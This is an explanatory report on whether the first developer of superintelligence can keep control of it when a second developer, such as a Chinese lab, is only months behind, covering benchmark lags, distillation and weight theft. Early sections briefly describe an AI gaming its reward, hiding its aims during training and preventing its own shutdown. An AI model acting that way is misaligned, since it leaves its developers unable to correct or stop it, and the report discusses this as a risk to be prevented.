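# Whether control of superintelligence is possible if a second developer is close behind the first

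## What is the argument, and what do "first" and "control" mean in it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying. Much of the debate about AI policy is about who will build it first, because people assume that developer will decide what happens next. That assumption may not hold if a second developer can build superintelligence a few weeks or months later. The first may not have had time to make its own system safe, and it will soon no longer be the only one influencing what happens.

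Here, the leader is the developer with the most capable AI, and the follower is the developer next behind it. Either may be a company or a state programme.

A few months could matter a great deal because AI already does part of the work of building better AI. This process is called recursive self-improvement when each more capable AI speeds up the research that produces the next. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how it could lead to an "intelligence explosion". Superintelligence would then come soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject call the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and they disagree about whether it would take days or decades.

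Safety takes time because of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train AI largely by rewarding behaviour, and a reward is only a proxy for what they want. Rendall and colleagues point out that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so the developer can't tell from that behaviour which goal the AI has. The developer might discover a bad goal only after deploying the system. By then it may be impossible to shut the system down, since a shutdown would defeat almost any goal it had, and a superintelligence would be clever enough to prevent one.

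### Two kinds of control

People use "control" in two senses here. Control of the system is a developer's ability to make its own AI do what the developer intends, and to correct or stop it. Exclusive control is being the only party that decides whether and how anyone builds or uses superintelligence.

Suppose company A finishes a superintelligence in March. The system does what A's engineers intend and stops when they tell it to. In June, company B finishes one too. A has control of its own system, but not exclusive control of superintelligence. Now suppose instead that B went bankrupt in February and no other developer is close, but A's system has hidden its aims since training and no longer accepts corrections. A has exclusive control in the sense that it is the only party with a decision to make, but it cannot steer its system.

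In an article on openness in AI development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) made a similar distinction. His "control problem" is how to design AI that does what its designers intend, which is what control of the system means here. His "political problem" is how to get the people and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. Exclusive control is at best one answer to this broader problem, and a bad one if the group in charge is small and selfish.

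### What it means to be first

There may be no clear threshold that a developer crosses to be first to superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of American and Chinese strategy from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that getting there a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China probably keeps its place in the world.

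In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared AI with two kinds of weapon. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, since there is no slightly worse bomb that destroys half a city. But when the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were only slightly less stealthy. Alexander, writing before GPT-5 existed, thought AI would be like the bomber except in a very fast takeoff, which he doubted. In that case, a country six months behind could find overnight that its rival had fusion power and starships. But a takeoff that fast leaves the winner no chance to debug the AI at one level before it reaches the next. A short lead is therefore worth most when the leader is least likely to keep control of its system.

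The leader's lead can be measured in several ways. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes them. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two AIs at one moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader's AI was as capable as the follower's is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could halt development before the follower caught up.

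Some invented numbers help. Score the leader's AI at 160 and the follower's at 100, and let both gain 10 points a month. The capability gap is 60 points and the calendar lag is six months, since the leader stood at 100 six months ago. One might expect the catch-up time to be six months too, and at a steady 10 points a month it would be. But suppose the follower's own research yields only 2 of those points. The other 8 come from diffusion, which is progress a follower gains from the leader's work by any route, such as copying, theft or reading what the leader publishes. In Gan's model diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month (here two fifteenths), so it dries up as the follower approaches a leader that has halted. After six months the follower is still about 19 points short. It draws level after about twelve. In symbols, if G is the gap at the halt, a the follower's own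 progress per month and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes per month, then

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

Gan's worked case also uses six and twelve months. These figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are inputs to a model, not measurements. Catch-up time can be shorter than the lag. When Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, the follower catches up in 4.4 months, because computing power has grown in the meantime and the same progress takes less time.

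### The argument in premises

1. Once the leader can build superintelligence, it needs some time, T, to make the system safe or to secure exclusive control.
2. The follower reaches the same capability after a lead, L.
3. L is shorter than T.
4. The leader cannot or will not stop the follower in the meantime.

Being first is not enough to ensure control, because the leader must either cut its safety work short or accept a second superintelligence that it does not control.

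Bostrom argued that developers may not be able to reduce T to zero by doing all the safety work beforehand, because part of the control mechanism might depend on the specifics of the AI. He imagined a case in which designing, implementing and testing that part takes six months after the rest of the AI is fully functional. In a tight race, a team that takes those six months may lose its lead to a less careful one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

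Safety can also reduce performance. Bostrom considered a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader with the safe AI could finish all its safety work in time and still fall behind as soon as a follower switched on the unsafe one. Measuring the lead in months doesn't account for this handicap, which may be the harder problem if it is permanent.

The bluntest version of the argument for exclusive control, as distinct from control of the system, is *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website addressed to people who want the United States to race China to AGI. It supposes that America wins by a year, or two at the most, and that China, now knowing that AGI is possible, starts a crash programme. America could use its lead to hack the Chinese programmes, bomb them, license the technology to Beijing to buy it off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very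 fast growth. The essay objects that advocates of racing do not say which of these they have in mind, or why a government would go through with it. T here is the time it takes to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, and it never ends if the leader is unwilling to do any of the things that would achieve this.

The time needed for safety and the time needed for exclusive control may also have to be added together, because a leader that plans to use its superintelligence to hold off the follower needs to be able to trust it first.

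L depends on what the leader does in the meantime. In the numerical example, the follower reaches 160 after six months if the leader keeps going, because there is always fresh work to copy, and after twelve if the leader halts. If the safety work takes nine months and requires a halt, the leader finishes three months before the follower catches up, although it would seem three months short if judged by the six-month calendar lag. Knowing that a rival is "six months behind" is therefore not enough to tell whether L is shorter than T.

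There are three ways to avoid this problem. First, the lead may be longer than the work requires, because the follower is further back than it looks or because the work goes quickly. Second, somebody may stop the follower by force, by law, or through an agreement that both slow down. Third, the follower may turn out to be as careful as the leader. In that case, every premise can hold and the second superintelligence still arrives, but its makers have it under control. That is good for safety but does not help a leader that wanted exclusive control.

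Under the argument's premises, the leader can still keep full control of its own AI if it does all its safety work and accepts that a rival will catch up. How bad that outcome is depends on the rival.

### From one project to several

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a single project might get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages sufficient for a project to "achieve complete world domination". A project with this advantage might go on to form a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top.

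Whether any project gets that far depends on the gap between it and the others. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, her summary of the relevant chapter, that a faster takeoff makes the gap bigger, and that earlier technology races had leads of a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts days, a follower some months behind has not begun its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If progress keeps accelerating, a follower that has begun may still be far less capable at that moment.

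Grace also published a dissent by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge tends to lose to the larger world around it, often after selling or leasing its invention. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. The leading developers now spend many times that sum, so they would need a smaller jump, but his point about diffusion does not depend on the budget. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) makes the sensible point that rivals need only enough power to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to get than the power to dominate.

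American policy circles still adopted the idea of a single winner. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, they came to believe that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. This belief led to a strategy of reaching AGI before China. Mateusz observes that most advocates of this strategy argue for securing an advantage but do not discuss what to do with one that isn't decisive.

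Expectations about the size of the lead have since become more modest. Anthropic, a leading American developer with a commercial interest in the matter, wrote in 2026 that Chinese AI was close behind. It thought the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted against evasion of export controls and against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Even in this hopeful case, a second developer would be one or two years behind the first.

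### A rival company and a rival state

Anthropic was writing about a rival state. The follower could equally be another company in the same country, and then the premise that nobody stops it looks much weaker. If both companies are American, the US government can order both to slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think it could do so today with essentially no further preparation, for instance by mandating a temporary pause on more capable models. The leader has no authority over its competitor but does not need it, and if anyone then has exclusive control, it is the government.

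Two states have no such authority over them. Gan notes that a common rule may coordinate domestic labs, but their government will still fear a foreign rival that moves at full speed. That leaves sabotage, force or a treaty. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, though they think either might risk war to prevent the other from gaining a decisive advantage.

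A leader can have both sorts of follower, say a domestic company three months behind and a foreign programme nine months behind. If the leader's government also holds back the domestic company, the lead that matters grows from three months to nine. A rule that slows the leader too could reduce that nine-month lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Gan's model partly supports this. When the leader halts, the follower slows but continues to advance, and in the worked case the leader has to start again within twelve months or lose its lead.

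## How close behind is the second developer?

In late 2026 the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be a few days or weeks apart. The best Chinese models are between two and eight months behind them, depending on who measures and how. Both figures are the calendar time between released models, which are well short of superintelligence.

### The leading American companies

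The research group Epoch AI puts models on a common scale by combining their results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on November 9, 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Until then the best score had risen by about 14 points a year, so the new record was worth

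(174 − 169) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

of progress at the usual rate. Anyone who took this for Anthropic's lead would have expected OpenAI to catch up in March. It took about a week. By November 17 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes them as the two models at the top of the index.

A frontier model takes more than a week to build, so OpenAI must have been developing GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic was developing Fable 5.2. The four months were only the gap between Anthropic's newest model and OpenAI's previous one.

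The timing also makes it very unlikely that OpenAI caught up by copying Fable 5.2, though it could have borrowed ideas more slowly. The AI Futures Project says that companies learn from each other's papers and products and hire each other's researchers, and thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within a year or so of one another. But two companies with similar staff, chips and methods could also reach the same level at the same time without borrowing anything, and we can't tell from a tie on the index which explanation is right.

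Mathematics offers a clearer case of parallel work. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a basic kind of logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16, with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model can't have got the idea from it. The announcement dates don't show which company had the result first.

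Google is a little further back. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, three points below the leaders at the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 157 in early September. At 14 points a year, a nine-point gain should take almost eight months, but Google's public score rose that much in about six weeks. Fable 5.2 then scored eight points higher than Argon. Public scores move in jumps because companies release finished models and not their daily progress.

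Small differences in score can reflect real differences in capability. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower, and a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score in October.

### China and open weights

Most published measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The lag of open-weight models can differ from China's lag, even though the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

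*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score to the day its own weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release in December. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before it published the weights, so China was at most about two months behind at that score.

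China could be closer still if its developers keep their best models closed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reported in May that they seemed to be moving that way, but this had not made much difference by then. In April, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same day, scored 152.

Other measures give longer lags than Raschka's. Epoch averages the lag on its own index over several months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks, in human working time, that open and closed models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* tests the same ability with a version of the Epoch index restricted to cybersecurity.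 The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a suite of benchmarks to compare the best publicly released American and Chinese models.

| Follower | Yardstick | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | General index | Raschka | 93 days |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
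| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Suite of benchmarks | CAISI | About 8 months |

All the named models in the table are Chinese. Some of the spread comes from which one the evaluators tested, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model only briefly.

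The size of the gap also depends on the type of task. AISI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Still, it fits what Epoch found when it gave six models samples of its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and that open-weight models struggled even with those. If followers are further behind on long, independent work, the general indexes understate how far behind they are at AI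 research, which is work of that kind.

Two of these measures give quite different results for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the two governments' institutes, found it far behind the leading American models at turning known software flaws into working attacks, as The Decoder reported. Kimi K3 was still ahead of GLM-5.2.

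Newer results suggest that followers have kept pace since. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that models with similar abilities had arrived. "Similar" slightly overstates GLM-5.3's abilities, since it scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index and Mythos Preview scored 165. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the newest Kimi did about as well as a closed model from June on three new, better defended networks. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same.

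Neither of those two models could complete AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model in July, never did. So a model that lags by a few months can fail every time at a task the leading model always completes.

### Months and points

A lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The model stayed the same, so 29 days later it was 93 days behind. The lag shrinks again when the follower releases a better model. Raschka's figures, which range from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Ergo, are from launch day, so they show each follower at its closest. An average such as Epoch's includes the time between releases and better shows how far behind a follower usually is.

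Converting points into months is even less reliable. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, but at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

One likely reason is that the leader's public score rises only when it releases a new model. Suppose it releases a model scoring 150 in January and one scoring 157 in July, and the follower releases a model scoring 151 in September. Going by release dates, the leader passed 151 in July, so the follower is two months behind. But if the leader was improving steadily between releases, it passed 151 in February, and the follower is about seven months behind.

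The scores are uncertain too. In the spring, Epoch's range was about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and about 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5. Eleven points is more than nine months of progress at the usual rate, so a difference of a month or two between published estimates is well within the uncertainty.

Mozilla found that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can do tasks that take a person twelve hours, the best open model can do tasks that take about seven.

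It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag for cyberattacks fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag rose from the three months reported in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. Given the uncertainty, a one-month change is too small to call a trend.

### Two estimates from interested parties and forecasters

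In 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast in its scenario that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028. It based this mainly on who has the chips. It assumed that China would pool most of its chips in one national project while American companies kept theirs separate, which would let China stay that close with far fewer chips. Most of the 2026 measurements fall within the three-to-six-month range, with some above it and some below.

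Anthropic said in May 2026 that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, which agrees with what Epoch and CAISI found that spring. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, because it competes with the Chinese developers and uses its paper to ask for policies that would hold them back. It hopes those policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but nobody has measured a lead that long in the models of 2026.

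If these figures are roughly right, the developer closest behind an American leader is another American company, which the US government could order to slow down. The closest developer that the government could not order to slow down is a few months further behind.

### What public scores leave out

All of these estimates rest on models that outsiders can test, but the leader may have a better model that they can't. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners two weeks before releasing it to the public. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the US government's request, according to *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners*. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Raschka's and CAISI's methods, which count public releases, leave it out.

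The size of the error depends on how long each side holds its models back:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

A follower that releases its model three months after the leader is really six months behind if the leader kept its model internal for four months before release and the follower kept its own for one. The gap between releases matches the true lag if both developers wait equally long, but outsiders rarely know how long either waited. For superintelligence, the delay before release could matter more than the gap between releases, because a developer could use the system for its own research without releasing it at all.

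Benchmarks also stop showing how far ahead the leader is once models get nearly everything right. Epoch had models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire, and at the basic difficulty the best ones won more than 90% of their games. At the hardest difficulty, Mantell and Stewart report, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, GPT-6 Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none. A follower can seem to catch up on an easy test because the leader has few points left to gain. After Mythos Preview completed AISI's older test network in April, AISI had to build harder ones, and two models have now solved the hardest of those. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with this problem by using different tests for each period and setting the best result in each to 100. By that method, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier.

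Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions. One would expect this difference if followers had trained on the public questions or on very similar material. But the private tests may also cover skills at which open models are weaker, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

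Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, came to a similar view in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). He thinks open-model developers are very good at keeping up on established benchmarks, but that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with the same score. Even so, he was surprised that the closed developers, with so much more computing power, had not pulled further ahead.

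AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. That error makes a follower look further behind, but it probably doesn't outweigh the effects of saturated tests, tuning and a leader's private models, which all make a follower look closer than it is. The true gap between the American leaders and China is therefore more likely to be over three months than under. Between Anthropic and OpenAI, these errors have no obvious direction, since both keep stronger models in-house. Either could have been some months ahead despite their tie in November.

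## How does a follower reproduce what the leader has built?

A follower can catch up by doing its own research or by copying part of the leader's work. Its method affects how much warning the leader gets and what happens if the leader slows down. A follower that does its own research carries on, while one that copies eventually runs out of things to copy.

### Research, papers and staff

Independent research is the slowest route, but the follower ends up with both the model and a team that knows how to build the next one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an example of this route.

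Chinese developers have to do this research with far less computing power, or compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. DeepSeek nevertheless came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning (training by reward) rather than from copying American models. He also considers Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents homegrown.

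A follower can learn from the leader's published papers and by hiring its engineers. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and a small lab called OpenAI used it to overtake Google. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, cite this as an example of how AI knowledge leaks. A paper is available to everyone at once, but readers still need chips, data and engineers to use it. Engineers who change employers can bring what papers tend to leave out, such as which approaches failed. Arbel and Tokson list poaching researchers among the main ways AI advances spread, but they don't estimate how much spreads this way. Poaching probably matters most between American companies, whose staff can change jobs without changing country.

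### Knowing that it can be done

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that extra computation before answering would give models new abilities. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale. Arbel and Tokson report that competitors then redirected their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

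The follower learns only one fact this way, and the leader can't sell the product without revealing it. It is harder to say how much time this saved DeepSeek, because four months is short enough that DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea when o1 came out.

Arbel and Tokson conclude from such cases that racing ahead often accelerates competitors. They write that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems. This is convincing as a claim about when the follower will reach a given level, because each thing the leader demonstrates, publishes or sells makes the follower's next step easier.

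If diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, as Gan assumes, a leader that speeds up gets further ahead even though the follower speeds up too. But both superintelligences then arrive earlier, and for someone who hopes to gain time for safety work, those dates may matter more than the gap.

### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word now covers any training on a stronger model's text, which developers usually collect through a paid API. The leader's weights stay on its servers, but the follower gets examples of how the stronger model reasons, writes code or uses tools.

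The think tank CNAS (2026) describes why such examples might be very useful. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers typically train it on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which it attempts hard problems and earns a reward for solving them. A model that starts RLVR stronger solves more of the problems, so it learns from more advanced ones. Developers can then use those gains in the initial training of the next model. A follower that distils can skip some of these rounds and begin from the leader's solutions.

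*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, improved when trained on worked solutions from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On a set of grade-school math problems, the model scored under 1% before training, about 3% after training on questions and bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on the worked solutions. On harder problems, it scored 1% before training, 11% after training on bare answers, and between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so a company that shows its customers only summaries makes this kind of copying less effective but doesn't prevent it.

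The student in that experiment could do almost nothing at the start, which is when examples should help most. A follower a few months behind the leader already has a capable model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that cutting off access to Western models would do little harm to Chinese work on RLVR, because a model learns better from its own attempts than from another model's. Another model's examples are useful for getting started, but a developer can manage without them by using some extra compute to sample many answers from its own model and train on the best. On this account, the hard parts are building varied practice problems that the model can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably.

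#### The accusations

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of what it called industrial-scale distillation, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of the same, with at least 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, attributes at least 13 million of the February exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. SCSP warns that these are Anthropic's allegations and that no one has independently verified the counts.

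Later accusations concern particular models. The US National Security Agency and other agencies reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026). Anthropic reported a Moonshot campaign between May and July and a 17-day Zhipu campaign in June and July. It also said Zhipu had distilled the cyber capabilities of several leading models while developing GLM-5.3, released in August. If that is right, the follower can release a model within weeks of collecting the data.

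Other American developers have also complained. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) cites news reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo of distilling its models, and that Google said attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone Gemini. Fedasiuk recounts that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection.

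*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers disputed the distillation claims within days, citing a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the American accusations came with arguments for chip export controls. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about chip supply.

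Some evidence doesn't depend on the word of the American companies or government. *Frontier models need only one text* tested whether three detectors could tell which model had written a text. All three attributed the writing of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 almost entirely to Claude, and that of MiniMax M2.5 mostly to Claude. The Claude text on the web, which any developer might pick up, would hardly explain why these models in particular sound so much like Claude. Reuters also reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

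Several Chinese developers therefore very likely trained on American outputs. How much capability they gained is much less clear. SCSP points out that benchmark scores can't separate homegrown progress from distilled progress. The counts of exchanges don't help much either, since DeepSeek had by far the fewest in Anthropic's disclosures but briefly had the strongest Chinese model in 2026. Fedasiuk expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

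### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the finished model the same day. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes users from "bedroom tinkerers" to large global firms who modify such models and run them on their own systems. The developer can't take the weights back, and users can remove the model's safeguards. But the weights don't come with the data and methods used to produce them, so the recipient still has to work out how to build a successor.

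American and Chinese developers both use this route to build on each other's work. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, an open model from Meta, and Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models.

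Open weights currently help the second-place developer only a little, because the strongest models are closed. They mainly help developers further behind. They would matter more if a follower caught up with the leader and then published its weights. The leader would have planned for one rival but would face everyone with the hardware to run the model.

### Stolen weights and secrets

A follower can steal the leader's model weights, which work immediately but only at the level the leader had reached when they were stolen. It can also steal algorithmic secrets, such as training methods and code, which show how to build the next model, though the follower still has to build it. These secrets are probably harder to protect than weights, because many employees need them every day and the important ones may fit in a short document.

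In 2024 the research organisation RAND published an assessment of how to protect model weights. Its highest security level, level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable states. *Implications of the AI security gap* quotes RAND's finding that some of the requirements for level 5, including security hardware designed for machine learning, still needed research and development. Level 5 also requires strict limits on outside software, which would be hard on a lab whose researchers use a lot of it. According to a talk summarised in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most labs were at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 5 might take five years of research and a massive investment.

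The companies had not promised much more. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* found that only Anthropic said it ultimately planned to protect its weights from state-level theft, and doubted that Anthropic would manage this by 2027. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, published the same year as RAND's assessment, criticised labs for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than that of defence projects.

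Two years later, outsiders were still getting in. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that Hacktron, a security startup, took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026 and reached the company's internal code. Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI #192* how hired or friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in third-party software. These intruders meant no harm, but code and internal messages are where one would look for algorithmic secrets, and a state would bring far greater resources. In October, Parrack (2026) still judged in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the leading labs were not on track to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so.

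A break-in of this kind is easier than stealing a model's weights, which are very large files. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* describes a theft of weights by DeepSeek as unlikely, because there were no secondary signs of one. It adds that probably only the victim would notice such a theft. The lack of publicly known cases is therefore only weak evidence that thefts haven't happened.

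#### A stolen researcher

Theft becomes much more dangerous once the leader has an automated researcher, an AI that can do the work of its best scientists. A follower that steals an ordinary model still needs its own people to do the research for the next one, but a stolen automated researcher can do that research itself. Harjas argues that such a theft would erase America's advantage at the worst possible moment and leave the labs without a lead that would give them time to work on safety.

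Suppose the leader is six months ahead and plans five months of safety work. A follower that relies on its own research catches up gradually, so the leader can watch its releases and adjust the plan. But if the follower steals the model on the first day, the lead disappears immediately, and the leader may keep working as though it still had five months. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could erase much or all of it overnight by theft or copying.

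The thief would still need chips to run the model on. Parrack puts America's total advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, and that of a leading American lab over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for others. He estimates that the lab's advantage would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both sides had equally capable AI. At that rate the leader gains 0.9 months of the follower's work every month, so to rebuild a lead worth six months of that work it would need

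6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6.7 months,

provided that nobody steals the improved model. Compute can thus restore a lead after a theft, but probably not in time for safety work that was due to happen in the meantime.

### What would be left if the leader slowed down?

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on the forum LessWrong on December 1, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider a case in which no deal with China is possible but American companies slow down together to gain time for safety and security. They argue that people who want to slow AI down are wrong to focus on the present lag, because it doesn't show how the gap would change during the slowdown, which is what matters in this case.

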